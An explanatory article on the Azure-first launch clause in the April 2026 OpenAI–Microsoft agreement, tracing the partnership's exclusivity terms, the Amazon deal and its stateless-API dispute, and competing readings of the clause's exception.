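# The Azure-first launch clause in the April 2026 OpenAI–Microsoft agreement

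## How OpenAI's models came to be tied to Azure, 2019 to October 2025

The Azure-first clause commits OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, to release its products first on Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service, with one exception. The two companies agreed to it on 27 April 2026, when they amended a partnership that dates from 2019. OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft (2026) announced the amendment in the same five bullet points, and the public knows the clause from that summary rather than from the contract. The bullet point containing the clause also lets OpenAI sell all its products through any cloud provider, which it could not do before.

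The order of release matters because cloud companies have become one of the main ways businesses get AI models. If a new OpenAI model is on Azure and not yet on Amazon's cloud, a customer that wants it at once has a reason to use Azure, and may buy other Azure services too. It is hard to say how strong that reason is. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), in *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), noted that customers in a survey considered OpenAI's models the best available, but that access to models had not so far strongly influenced customers' choice of cloud.

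Microsoft was once OpenAI's only supplier of computing power. It lost that position well before April 2026, but until then it was still, with narrow exceptions, the only cloud company that could sell access to OpenAI's models, a much stronger position than a head start.

### Renting out computers and reselling models

A cloud provider owns data centres full of computers and rents out computing capacity over the internet. Customers add or drop capacity as they need it, and can get in seconds what might take them months to build. The three largest providers are Amazon Web Services (AWS), Azure and Google Cloud.

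AI developers need unusually large amounts of computing power. They use it to train a model, by running enormous amounts of data through it until it performs well, and for inference, which is running the finished model to answer each request. Both require specialised chips, fast networks between them and a great deal of cooling. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a report by the staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), cites figures from 2024 that show the scale. Dario Amodei, head of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, put the cost of the models then in training at close to $1 billion each. Microsoft's capital spending reached $19 billion in a single quarter, nearly all of it for cloud and AI.

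Cloud providers also resell models. A business that wants a model inside its own software usually reaches it through an application programming interface (API). The software sends a request over the internet and receives the model's answer, and the business typically pays by the amount of data sent and received. It can buy this access from the model's developer or from a cloud provider that offers models from several developers. Azure's catalogue of models is now called Microsoft Foundry. The AWS equivalent is Amazon Bedrock, which the delivery company DoorDash uses for the models behind its voice assistant. Microsoft has told customers that Azure gives them the same models they would get from OpenAI, plus Azure's security controls and private networking.

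Committed-spend contracts give customers another reason to buy models from their existing cloud provider. A large customer promises to spend a set sum with one provider over several years in exchange for a discount. FTC staff cited an industry guide that described a 6 percent discount as reasonable for a commitment of $1 million a year to AWS, and found Google advertising about 56 percent off certain AI hardware for a three-year commitment. A company that still owes AWS three years of spending will look there first for its AI models.

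AI developers sign such commitments too, as customers. In the partnerships that the FTC staff studied, the developers had to spend a large part of the cloud company's investment on that company's services. The staff called this "circular spending". It lowers the cloud company's risk, since much of the money returns as revenue and the company keeps the hardware. One cloud company noted in an internal document that it could resell the capacity or use it itself if its partner ran out of money.

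OpenAI can get computing power from one company and let another resell its models. For example, it might rent machines from Oracle to train a model without giving Oracle any right to sell that model. The API involves both activities because every request has to run on some company's computers. A rule that keeps the API on Azure therefore determines both which cloud company may resell it and whose machines run it, even when the customer buys directly from OpenAI.

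### Microsoft's first billion, 2019

OpenAI first used AWS, under a deal that gave it $50 million of computing for $10 million in committed funds, according to GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site that reviewed more than 200 documents from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. In August 2016 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, told Musk of a better offer from Microsoft, a donation of $50 million of computing over three years. That November OpenAI and Microsoft announced that OpenAI would use Azure as its "primary" cloud platform.

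The word returns in the April 2026 announcement, where Microsoft "remains OpenAI's primary cloud partner", and its early history is a caution against reading much into it. In 2017 OpenAI asked Microsoft for a huge expansion of computing power to train a system that could beat the best human players of the video game *Dota 2*. Microsoft's cloud executives thought the cost prohibitive and turned the project down, and OpenAI contracted with Google for it. Being primary had neither obliged Microsoft to supply everything nor kept a competitor out. (Musk's side chose these exhibits to support his case, so they are a partial record.)

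When Microsoft announced a $1 billion investment in OpenAI on 22 July 2019, OpenAI (2019) wrote that Microsoft would become its "exclusive cloud provider". According to Microsoft (2019), OpenAI would move its services to Azure, and the two companies would build new supercomputing technology there.

The wording on sales was softer, with Microsoft becoming the "preferred partner" for commercialising OpenAI's technology. OpenAI explained that it needed a lot of capital for computing, that building its own product would change its focus, and that it would instead license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". It used AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean a system that could master a field to the level of a world expert, and master more fields than any one person. The first deal therefore already limited Microsoft's commercial role to what OpenAI made on the way to AGI.

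OpenAI had capped its investors' profits. In internal emails that GeekWire reported, Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, wrote that if OpenAI succeeded, revenue from its Azure contract would far exceed any capped return on the shares.

Who could sell OpenAI's models in these first years is less clear than who ran them. According to the CMA, which examined the contracts, the 2019 agreements made Microsoft solely responsible for commercialising new technology from the partnership, and OpenAI gained permission to commercialise only under the 2021 agreements. Yet OpenAI (2020) called the API it launched in June 2020 its first commercial product, and said it would keep offering GPT-3, its language model at the time, through the API while licensing the model to Microsoft. Microsoft may have consented. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 that Microsoft had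 let OpenAI keep the right to commercialise its own technology despite Microsoft's exclusive licence (Piedmont Exedra, 2026). Because the CMA redacted confidential passages from its published findings, there is no way to check when that permission began or how far it went.

### Everything on Azure, 2023

Microsoft invested up to $2 billion more in March 2021 and $10 billion in January 2023. The 2023 investment came with the tightest version of the arrangement. Microsoft (2023) announced that Azure would power all of OpenAI's work "across research, products and API services". OpenAI (2023) wrote that Azure would "remain" the exclusive cloud provider, which is consistent with its 2019 statement. Some later accounts, such as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026), date the exclusivity from 2023, when it was actually renewed.

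By then customers could get the models from OpenAI through its own API or from Microsoft through the Azure OpenAI Service, a forerunner of what Foundry offers now. Carpenter (2023) reported in *Microsoft leveraged its cloud business to access OpenAI’s tech* that Microsoft had announced broad access for its Azure customers a week before the new investment. An AWS customer could still send requests to OpenAI's API over the internet, but could not buy OpenAI's models from AWS alongside its other cloud services and under the same contract.

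The CMA's account of the 2023 contract is the most detailed public description of the tie. The contract was to run for about eight years, to 2030. It required Microsoft to build a series of supercomputers and OpenAI to buy them. OpenAI had to host all its models and services "solely on Microsoft Azure". Microsoft held an exclusive licence to OpenAI's intellectual property, with carve-outs, including for AGI, though OpenAI kept identical rights for itself. Each company could sell the technology independently, subject to restrictions that are mostly blacked out in the CMA's account.

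The CMA found that Microsoft's control of computing power let it put significant pressure on OpenAI. It also found that some conduct by Microsoft, the description of which is redacted, had affected OpenAI's ability to commercialise its models and to work with companies that used other clouds. In early 2023, OpenAI approached Microsoft about a collaboration with a firm whose software competed with a Microsoft product. The collaboration did not go ahead, and the firm seems to have built its product on OpenAI's ordinary API instead. The published decision does not establish that Microsoft blocked the collaboration.

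Microsoft had reasons to want more than cloud revenue from OpenAI. Nadella testified that building a supercomputer for OpenAI meant denying scarce capacity to Microsoft's own AI teams, and GeekWire quoted him as saying that Microsoft was "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI". In an internal email of April 2022, he wrote that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft, a reference to how Microsoft had supplied software for IBM's personal computers and then outgrown IBM. He relied on the licence to protect Microsoft from the same outcome. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive, told the same court that the company had collected roughly $9.5 billion in revenue through the relationship, according to Quartz (2026).

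None of the announcements up to this point contains a rule about the order of launches. Microsoft didn't need one against rival clouds, which couldn't sell the API, but OpenAI could still have released models through its own API before they reached Azure. FTC staff studied Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and those of Amazon and Google with Anthropic, and found that at least one of the three effectively barred the developer from releasing a new model itself before launching it on the partner's cloud. One cloud company called getting models at the same time its "core ask". The FTC anonymised both findings, so neither is evidence about Microsoft and OpenAI in particular, but they show that cloud companies were bargaining over launch dates well before April 2026.

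### The right of first refusal, January 2025

OpenAI's demand for computing power grew quickly, and on 21 January 2025 Microsoft announced that it would have a right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's new capacity, replacing its exclusive right to do so.

Microsoft's right of first refusal gave it the first chance to supply computing power when OpenAI wanted more. The CMA explained that if Microsoft did not supply the full amount, OpenAI could get the rest from other companies but could not use their machines for API work. For example, OpenAI could rent capacity from Oracle to train a model or run ChatGPT, but not to answer requests from customers' software through the API. How long Microsoft had to decide, and whether it had to match a competitor's price, is not public because the CMA redacted the mechanics.

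Separately, Microsoft allowed OpenAI to build extra capacity, mainly for research and training. This made Stargate possible, a venture with SoftBank, Oracle and the Emirati investment firm MGX that planned to invest an initial $100 billion in AI infrastructure for OpenAI in the United States. OpenAI also made a large new commitment to buy Azure services, but neither Microsoft nor the CMA disclosed the size of the commitment.

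The rule on sales did not change. Microsoft said the API "is exclusive to Azure, runs on Azure", and it continued to sell the models through its own Azure OpenAI Service. Under this API exclusivity, no other cloud company could offer the API, and even requests that customers sent directly to OpenAI ran on Microsoft's computers. Microsoft said the arrangement would last for the duration of the contract, through 2030.

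Microsoft told the CMA that it was no longer OpenAI's exclusive computing supplier in practice. The CMA accepted that the change reduced OpenAI's reliance on Microsoft, and took this into account when it decided on 5 March 2025 that Microsoft did not control OpenAI's commercial policy. It still found that Microsoft could use computing power to exert "a high degree of influence", and it listed Microsoft's exclusive hold on API work among the important limits on OpenAI's new freedom.

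### The agreement of October 2025

The next contract accompanied a change in OpenAI's corporate form. On 28 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that its business would become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and that Microsoft supported the move. Microsoft's stake was roughly 27 percent, counting all owners and assuming that convertible investments become shares. The companies valued the stake at about $135 billion, which implies a value of about $500 billion for all of OpenAI's business. Without dilution from OpenAI's recent funding rounds, the stake would have been 32.5 percent.

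OpenAI contracted to buy an additional $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's computing business. OpenAI announced both terms in one sentence, and it is reasonable to read them as a trade of possible future business for promised purchases, though neither company called them that. The promised purchases were worth about nineteen times the $13 billion that Microsoft had committed to OpenAI by then. The announcement gives no schedule for the spending and does not mention what happens if OpenAI falls behind. From this point, the purchase contract was the main thing keeping OpenAI's computing on Azure, and OpenAI could buy any further computing from whichever supplier it liked.

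In January the companies had tied API exclusivity to a contract that ran through 2030. Under the new agreement, it would last until OpenAI declared that it had built AGI and an independent panel of experts verified the declaration. The panel was new, and it meant that OpenAI could not end the exclusivity by its own declaration alone. The announcement does not name the panel's members, define AGI or set out a test for it. OpenAI's 2019 description of AGI, which refers to mastering more fields than any one human, would be a poor basis for settling a commercial dispute.

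The agreement also made some openings in the rule:

- OpenAI could provide API access to US government national security customers on any cloud.
- It could release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, if they met certain capability criteria. Azure has no natural hold over a model of that kind.
- It could develop some products jointly with other companies. Where these were API products they would be exclusive to Azure, while "non-API products may be served on any cloud provider".

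The sentence about non-API products is ambiguous. It appears in the bullet point on joint development, so it might cover only products that OpenAI makes with a partner, or everything it sells outside the API. The broader reading fits better with the rest of the agreement, since Microsoft had given up its claim on new computing capacity and described its remaining exclusivity as applying to the API. But OpenAI did not define an API product. ChatGPT, which people use through an app or a website, is plainly not one. A service that lets a company's software call on OpenAI's models while also storing the company's data and tracking its work could be classified either way. This became a practical question four months later, when Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, as GeekWire reported.

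Until then the two sides of the relationship stood as follows.

| Date | Who could supply computing power to OpenAI | Who could sell OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Microsoft only | Microsoft, as "preferred partner"; OpenAI also sold through its own API from June 2020 |
| January 2023 | Microsoft only, for research, products and the API | OpenAI directly, and Microsoft through Azure |
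| January 2025 | Microsoft had first refusal on new capacity; others could fill a shortfall or supply approved research and training capacity; API work stayed on Azure | OpenAI directly, and Microsoft through Azure; no other cloud could offer the API |
| October 2025 | Any provider, except for API work, which stayed on Azure apart from national security customers; OpenAI owed Azure $250 billion of additional purchases | API: OpenAI and Microsoft until a panel verified AGI, with any cloud allowed for US national security customers. Non-API products: any cloud, at least for those made with partners |

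## The Amazon deal that strained the contract, February to April 2026

The undefined line between API and non-API products began to matter on 27 February 2026, when OpenAI (2026) announced a partnership with Amazon. The two companies planned to sell businesses a service for running AI agents on AWS. These agents, programs that carry out tasks over many steps, would depend on OpenAI's models at every step.

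### What Amazon and OpenAI agreed

Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, the largest share of a $110 billion funding round. SoftBank and Nvidia put up $30 billion each. The round valued OpenAI at $730 billion before the new money.

Only $15 billion of Amazon's investment was due on 31 March. According to Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), a filing with the US securities regulator, Amazon could buy the other $35 billion of shares at any time, but had to buy them once OpenAI met "specified milestones" or listed its shares in the United States. That commitment would lapse at the end of 2028 if neither had happened.

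The milestones are not public because Amazon blacked them out of the contract it filed, *Equity Commitment* (2026), along with the conditions headed "Specified Event(s)" and "Commercial Agreements". While the companies were still negotiating, Muppidi, Gardizy and Holmes of The Information reported in *Amazon's $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI Could Hinge on IPO, AGI*, citing three people involved, that the later money might depend on a stock market listing or on AGI. Altman told CNBC that OpenAI was "not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached". A payment that falls due at AGI would still be consistent with that statement. Amazon ultimately paid without a listing. Drecksler (2026), in *Amazon finishes paying out its $50B OpenAI investment*, reported from a later filing that $13.7 billion went to OpenAI in the second quarter of 2026 and $21.3 billion after the end of June. Amazon did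 not name the milestones in that filing either.

Amazon and OpenAI had signed an unpublished joint collaboration agreement to make services using OpenAI's models available on AWS. GeekWire's *How Amazon's $50B OpenAI deal actually works* found that Amazon's obligation to invest the $35 billion would end if this agreement ended. OpenAI therefore risked losing that investment as well as future sales if Microsoft could stop the services, though it is not clear that a successful challenge by Microsoft would have ended the agreement.

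OpenAI also added $100 billion over eight years to an existing $38 billion contract for AWS computing. It committed to use about 2 gigawatts of capacity on Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip, which is roughly the output of two large nuclear power plants. Nothing in the published October terms stood in the way of this, since Microsoft had given up its right of first refusal on new computing capacity. The difficulty lay in what AWS would sell:

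- **The Stateful Runtime Environment.** Amazon and OpenAI would build this service together and offer it through Bedrock. It would run a customer's agents and keep track of their work. By late April its name was Amazon Bedrock Managed Agents, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to make its models available via Amazon's servers* (2026).
- **OpenAI Frontier.** This is OpenAI's own platform for building, deploying and managing teams of agents across a company's systems. AWS would be its exclusive third-party cloud distributor, so a customer could buy it from OpenAI or from AWS, but not from another outside cloud company.

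### Where "stateless" came in

Microsoft and OpenAI issued a joint statement on the day of the Amazon announcement (Microsoft, 2026). They wrote that the October terms had not changed, that their agreements had "always contemplated" collaborations like the one with Amazon, and that Azure "remains the exclusive cloud provider of stateless OpenAI APIs". They added that Azure would host any stateless API calls to OpenAI's models that resulted from a collaboration between OpenAI and another company, "including Amazon".

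The October announcement distinguished API products from non-API products, while the February statement distinguished stateless APIs from, by implication, stateful ones. The newer distinction may already have been in the contract, or the companies may have agreed on a way to describe a contract that did not settle the matter. Either way, both companies could rely on the new wording.

A stateless API keeps nothing from one request to the next, so a program asking a follow-up question must resend the earlier exchange. Ordinary chatbots also work this way, as Tom's Hardware explained in *Microsoft considering suing OpenAI over Altman's recent deal with Amazon, report claims*. They seem to remember because separate software stores the conversation and the model processes all of it again at every turn.

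Businesses that want an agent to do longer jobs have to build much more of this separate software. According to OpenAI's *Introducing the Stateful Runtime Environment for Agents in Amazon Bedrock* (2026), developers using stateless APIs must work out for themselves how to store the agent's state, call other software, handle errors and resume long tasks safely. The new runtime would do this for them. It would carry forward a "working context" that included the agent's history, its progress through the task, and the limits on what it may see and do.

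So the service would certainly be stateful. But software around the model can handle memory and permissions, while the model itself still answers one self-contained request at a time.

### One agent and five model calls

Suppose a shop uses the runtime on AWS to handle refunds, and a customer complains about a late parcel.

1. The runtime sends the complaint to the model, which answers that it needs the order record. The runtime checks that the agent may see the record, then reads it from the shop's database on AWS.
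2. The runtime sends the complaint and the record. The model concludes that the parcel was late and proposes a refund.
3. The runtime adds the shop's refund rules. The model finds that a refund of this size needs a manager's approval, and the runtime waits until the next day for the manager to give it.
4. The runtime sends the case again with the approval, and the model writes an instruction for the payment system.
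5. The runtime confirms the payment, and the model writes a reply to the customer. The runtime then stores a note of the case in the agent's memory.

The agent has called the model five times. The runtime stored the case overnight, and each request contained everything relevant so far, so the model did not need to store the case itself.

According to TechSpot, OpenAI held that Microsoft's exclusivity covered only stateless access to models, and that OpenAI could build products with other companies if it did not offer them primarily as APIs. On that reading, the shop is buying an agent service and never sends requests directly to the model, so the whole job, including the five calls, can run on AWS.

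Microsoft's position was that a system of this kind could not work in practice without stateless API calls. On that reading, AWS may hold the database, the runtime and the memory, but each of the five calls has to go to Azure. The October wording could also support a stricter reading. The shop's software has to send instructions to the runtime through an interface, which could make the runtime itself an API product. If so, it is one developed with a third party, and Amazon cannot offer it on AWS at all.

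| Part of the job | OpenAI's reading | Microsoft's reading | Runtime as an API product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shop's own database | AWS | AWS | AWS |
| Runtime, permissions and waiting for approval | AWS | AWS | Azure |
| The five model calls | AWS | Azure | Azure |
| The agent's stored memory | AWS | AWS | Azure |

The February statement seems to favour Microsoft. OpenAI had publicly agreed that stateless calls arising from its work with Amazon would run on Azure, and the five calls look stateless. OpenAI's best answer is probably that they are not API calls as the contract uses the term. Engineers call almost any interface between two programs an "API", but a contract could use the word only for an interface that a company sells to customers. When the runtime calls the model inside a finished service, no customer is buying access to that interface. It is impossible to say which side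 was right without the contract's definitions.

The companies could have avoided the problem by having the runtime on AWS send its model requests to Azure. In Network World's *OpenAI’s $50B AWS deal puts its Microsoft alliance to the test*, Info-Tech analyst Bickley said Microsoft would get paid for Frontier's model usage if Frontier only organised calls to a model hosted on Azure. But The Decoder's *OpenAI's AWS deal may undermine Microsoft's Azure exclusivity rights*, relaying a report by The Information, described a runtime that would run OpenAI's models entirely on AWS infrastructure.

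Microsoft would still have earned something, because its share of OpenAI's revenue included revenue from OpenAI's partnerships with other cloud providers, as the joint statement confirmed. But it stood to lose the payment for hosting the calls and much of the advantage of being the only cloud company that could sell OpenAI's models. An AWS customer who could get those models inside an agent service had less need to go to Azure for them.

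The plans for Frontier were also hard to reconcile. Microsoft and OpenAI wrote in February that Frontier would "continue to be hosted on Azure", and GeekWire took this to include Frontier bought through AWS. The corrected version of Axios' *Amazon's OpenAI deal aims to leapfrog Microsoft* (2026) reported that Bedrock would handle inference for customers who bought Frontier from Amazon, while Azure would handle it for those who bought from OpenAI. Both accounts could be true if Frontier's management software stayed on Azure and the agents' model calls ran on AWS. This explanation fits OpenAI's earlier statement that its new Trainium capacity would support Frontier. That arrangement would also raise the question of the five calls again.

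### The reported threat to sue

On 18 March 2026 the Financial Times reported that Microsoft was considering legal action against Amazon and OpenAI. Most other accounts of the threat are based on that story. Tanna (2026) relayed it for Reuters in *Microsoft considers legal action over $50 billion Amazon-OpenAI cloud deal, FT reports*, noting that the news agency could not immediately verify it.

The threat came from one anonymous person, whom the Financial Times described as familiar with Microsoft's position: "We know our contract. We will sue them if they breach it." The newspaper also reported, citing unnamed sources, that Microsoft executives thought the plan unworkable and a violation of the spirit of the agreement, if not the letter. That qualification suggests they were not sure the plan broke the contract's actual terms. Meanwhile, the companies were in talks to settle the matter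 before Frontier launched on AWS.

Someone familiar with OpenAI's side disagreed, telling the newspaper that OpenAI considered the two deals compatible, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Considers Suing to Halt Amazon-OpenAI Cloud Deal*. The person added that Microsoft was unlikely to sue while regulators were investigating its cloud business, because a lawsuit would invite more scrutiny. With talks under way, each side had an interest in sounding confident in the press.

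Microsoft was more careful on the record. Its spokesperson repeated to PYMNTS the February sentence about stateless APIs and said Microsoft was confident that OpenAI understood the importance of "living up to this legal obligation". The spokesperson did not accuse OpenAI of a breach or say whether Microsoft was considering a lawsuit. BTW Media, in *Microsoft weighs legal challenge over Amazon OpenAI cloud deal*, found no public court filing or ruling. It also corrected a common simplification in the headlines by explaining that the $50 billion was Amazon's investment in OpenAI, not the price of the disputed cloud service.

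At about the same time, OpenAI was telling prospective investors in the funding round about its dependence on Microsoft. CNBC reported in March on a document OpenAI had given them, which included a risk section like the one in an IPO prospectus. In it, OpenAI said Microsoft supplied "a substantial portion of our financing and compute". It warned that its business could suffer "if Microsoft modifies or terminates its commercial partnership with us", or if OpenAI failed to diversify its business partners.

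Companies routinely list risks of this kind, so the warning is not evidence that OpenAI expected a break. Selling through Amazon reduced one of the two risks in the warning but, if Microsoft considered it a breach, increased the other. The same document put OpenAI's estimated computing commitments at roughly $665 billion through 2030. The $250 billion of Azure purchases it had promised in October would be more than a third of that, if OpenAI counted all of them in the total.

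### Selling the service under the old rule

Amazon's sales staff had to describe the runtime without appearing to offer what only Microsoft could sell. Shopifreaks' *Amazon Prepared Internal Talking Points for Sales Teams to Navigate Sensitive Questions* (2026) summarised a memo on how to do this. Staff could say that the runtime "is powered by" OpenAI's models or "integrates with" them. They could not say that it "enables access to" the models or present it as a way of passing requests through to GPT. The Information reported that the companies' description of the service had confused AI buyers.

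Many of those customers may have wanted only the models. In April Denise Dresser, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, told staff in a memo that the Microsoft partnership had "limited our ability to meet enterprises where they are", which for many was Bedrock. GeekWire, citing CNBC, reported that Dresser also called demand for the Amazon offering since February "frankly staggering". The memo was internal and meant to encourage a sales team, so it is weak evidence of the size of that demand, but it shows that Dresser regarded the contract as an obstacle.

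The fullest account of the product under the old rule is Ben Thompson's interview with Altman and Matt Garman, the head of AWS, for Stratechery, a technology business newsletter. Thompson recorded it on 24 April, three days before Microsoft and OpenAI announced the amendment, and published it the day after the announcement.

Thompson said he understood the pitch to be that Amazon and OpenAI had packaged OpenAI's models inside an AWS service that handled identity, permissions, stored state and logging. He distinguished this from making the models themselves available on AWS ("I don't think that's allowed"). Altman called the description "pretty good". Thompson later asked whether the difference from Azure was that Azure customers had direct access to the API, while Amazon's customers would get a managed service. Altman agreed.

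Garman said some AWS customers were already building agents with OpenAI's models. They used AgentCore, Amazon's set of components for building agents, and called OpenAI's API directly, "not natively inside of Bedrock". These customers had to connect the parts themselves, and their requests left AWS to reach the model. Garman said the joint product would keep each customer's data inside its own private network on AWS and run the models through Bedrock on a mix of Trainium and other chips.

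Three days before the old rule ended, the head of AWS described a service that is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's reading of the contract. If the shop's data never leaves its private network on AWS, the runtime cannot be sending the complaint and the order record to Azure five times, so all five calls must run on Amazon's side.

Thompson also asked Altman whether the arrangement was "scoped correctly" and would cause no trouble later. Altman said he expected some change over time, but felt "very good about this as a way to start". He may already have known that an amendment was close, so his answer is poor evidence of how confident OpenAI had been in March, when Microsoft was reportedly considering a lawsuit.

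Late on Sunday, Thompson heard that Microsoft would make an announcement the next morning and wondered whether it would be a pre-emptive lawsuit. Instead, Microsoft and OpenAI announced that OpenAI could sell all its products on any cloud, so they no longer had to decide whether the five calls were API calls.

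## What the clause of 27 April 2026 says and leaves open

Under the April amendment, Microsoft gave up API exclusivity and received a promise about timing. Microsoft and OpenAI published that promise in a single sentence with three parts:

- Microsoft "remains OpenAI’s primary cloud partner".
- "OpenAI products will ship first on Azure".
- The exception: OpenAI must do this "unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support the necessary capabilities".

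The next sentence reads: "OpenAI can now serve all its products to customers across any cloud provider."

The companies defined none of these phrases, though they promised "long-term clarity" in the announcement's subheading. The whole announcement is 242 words long, according to the technology writer M.G. Siegler in *Microsoft Claws Away 'The Clause' as OpenAI Claws Back Some Independence*. The contract is presumably far longer, and a definition in it could overturn any reading based on the announcement.

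### Primary partner, products and Azure

"Remains" describes a position Microsoft already held, while "will ship" is a commitment. The companies did not say how they measure "primary". It could mean the cloud where OpenAI spends the most, the one that handles most of its requests, or the one that gets products first. In the last case, the phrase adds nothing to the rest of the sentence. OpenAI could move most of its computing to other suppliers and still call Microsoft its primary partner without contradicting the announcement.

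Microsoft's earlier exclusivity applied only to API products, but the new promise covers "products" without that limit. Microsoft therefore seems to have exchanged a strong right over API products for a weaker one that covers all of OpenAI's products.

The companies are unlikely to have meant the clause to cover every product. People get ChatGPT from OpenAI's own website and app, so it is unclear what launching it first on Azure would involve. OpenAI also plans to sell consumer devices. SiliconANGLE reported that the October 2025 revision excluded the intellectual property behind them from Microsoft's licence, and it would be odd to give Microsoft priority on a device whose technology it has no right to use.

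Products that OpenAI builds with another company are harder to classify. The agent service on AWS could count as an OpenAI product, which Azure should get first, or as an Amazon product that uses OpenAI's models, which OpenAI could launch on AWS without offering Azure anything. The companies may therefore have to decide whose product a joint service is.

"On Azure" could mean that a product runs there or that customers can buy it there. If the product only has to run there, OpenAI could keep its promise by releasing a model through its own API from Microsoft's data centres, without giving Microsoft anything new to sell in Foundry. Microsoft would earn hosting revenue but gain no advantage over AWS in attracting customers. The sentence about serving products "to customers across any cloud provider" is about sales, which makes it more likely that the launch promise is also about sales.

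### When a product has shipped first

Suppose OpenAI releases a new model in these steps:

1. On Monday it puts the model in ChatGPT and its own API.
2. On Tuesday selected Azure customers get a limited preview through Foundry.
3. On Thursday selected AWS customers get a limited preview through Bedrock.
4. Two weeks later the model reaches general availability on Bedrock.
5. A week after that it reaches general availability on Foundry.

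Whether OpenAI has kept its promise depends on several terms that neither company has published:

- Do OpenAI's own channels count? If they do, OpenAI broke the promise on Monday, unless its API was running on Azure and that was enough. They probably don't count, since the companies wrote the sentence as part of a bullet point about cloud providers. In that case a customer willing to buy directly from OpenAI could have the model before any Azure customer.
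- Does a limited preview count as shipping? If it does, Azure was two days ahead of AWS. If only general availability counts, Azure was a week behind.
- How long must the head start be? Two days is enough if "first" only means earlier. If the contract requires 30 days, AWS got its preview four weeks too soon.
- May both clouds launch on the same day? OpenAI might argue that Azure is still first if no other cloud is ahead of it. Microsoft would answer that a shared launch gives it nothing that AWS does not also get.

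The published wording is compatible with both a one-day head start and a six-month one. The value of the head start depends mostly on how long it lasts compared with how long a model stays current. If OpenAI replaced its best model every six months, a six-month head start would mean Azure always had exclusive access to the best model. A one-day head start would be worth very little, because a large company may need weeks to test a model before relying on it.

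### Four cases for the exception

The exception has two conditions, that Microsoft "cannot" support the necessary capabilities and that it "chooses not to". Siegler called the "and" between them "seemingly a pretty important" word. On that reading, Microsoft's inability releases OpenAI only if Microsoft also explicitly declines.

Much of the press coverage changed the clause's "and" to "or". In *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, Foley (2026) wrote that Azure would come first unless Microsoft was "unable or unwilling" to supply what was needed. PPC Land, Neowin's *OpenAI goes multi-cloud as Microsoft agreement shifts to non-exclusive* and w.media's *Microsoft and OpenAI revise partnership terms* (2026) also used "or" in their paraphrases. Windows Central used "or" in its summary but quoted the original sentence, with "and", below the summary. SiliconANGLE and MT Newswires' *Microsoft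 to no Longer Pay Revenue Share to OpenAI, License Now Non-Exclusive* (2026) kept the "and".

Foley and PPC Land did not attribute the "or" to OpenAI or Microsoft, and probably smoothed out an awkward phrase. Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft appears to have clarified the wording in public. The choice of word changes the result in two of the four cases. In the table, "free" means OpenAI may launch the product on another cloud before Azure. The last column gives a third reading, in which Microsoft may take time to catch up.

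| Can Azure support the product now? | Does Microsoft want to support it? | Literal "and" | "Or" | Catch-up reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Azure first | Azure first | Azure first |
| Yes | No | Azure first | Free | Azure first |
| No | Yes | Azure first | Free | OpenAI waits while Microsoft builds |
| No | No | Free | Free | Free |

Taken literally, "and" releases OpenAI from launching first on Azure only if Azure cannot support a product and Microsoft also doesn't want to support it. Oddly, OpenAI would still have to launch first on Azure when Azure cannot run the product, as long as Microsoft would like to support it. The same would be true if Azure could run the product but Microsoft didn't want it there.

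Reading "and" as "or" avoids both problems, and everyday English gives this reading some support. A shop that closes "on Saturdays and Sundays" closes on each of those days, although no day is both. The companies may similarly have meant to cover cases where Microsoft cannot support a product and cases where it chooses not to. OpenAI would then have to launch on Azure first only when Microsoft was both able and willing to support the product.

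The catch-up reading keeps the "and" and explains why Microsoft would still have a choice when Azure cannot support a product today, since Microsoft can decide whether to build what is missing. Suppose an OpenAI product needs a kind of agent memory that AWS offers and Azure does not. If Microsoft declines to build that feature, OpenAI can launch on AWS at once. If Microsoft says it will have the feature in four months, OpenAI has to wait for it before launching on either Azure or AWS.

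Under this reading, Microsoft could choose to catch up whenever a competitor had better technology. The arrangement would need a deadline, because otherwise Microsoft could delay a product indefinitely by promising to build the technology and then working slowly. The companies have announced neither a deadline nor a procedure of this kind, so this reading is an inference from the clause's wording.

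The clause does not make fully clear what happens to a product that Microsoft could host but does not want. If OpenAI's next agent service competed directly with one of Microsoft's own, Microsoft could decline it under the "or" reading, and OpenAI could then take it to AWS. Under the literal and catch-up readings, the exception would not apply because Azure can run the service, so Microsoft could keep it off every competing cloud by refusing to carry it.

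OpenAI probably did not agree to such a veto. It would undercut the next sentence of the announcement, which allows OpenAI to serve all its products on any cloud. Courts in common-law countries are also reluctant to let a company hold its partner to a condition that the company has made impossible to meet. If Microsoft turned a product down, it would probably lose its claim to have that product first.

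If so, the choice between "and" and "or" matters in practice only for products that Microsoft wants but Azure cannot yet support. OpenAI can launch such a product elsewhere immediately if the word is "or", but if it is "and", OpenAI must first give Microsoft time to add the needed support to Azure.

The exception affects only which cloud comes first, and OpenAI may sell on any cloud whether or not it applies. Two of the press accounts also misstate its purpose. Windows Central treated it as a condition for using other clouds at all, writing that OpenAI can work with other companies if Microsoft cannot or chooses not to provide what it needs. PPC Land described it as a new formal mechanism for moving work elsewhere when Azure falls short, but OpenAI could already do that for everything except API work, and the April amendment lifted the restriction on API work.

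### What counts as a necessary capability

Siegler expected the clause to cause a dispute, perhaps over a product built for AI chips such as Trainium or Google's TPUs. Azure could not run such a product as designed. But Microsoft might be able to offer customers the same service on other chips, and could argue that Trainium was OpenAI's preference rather than a necessity. If the contract lets OpenAI decide what is necessary, OpenAI can use the exception by designing products for chips Azure lacks, but Azure will qualify much more often if it only has to deliver an equivalent result.

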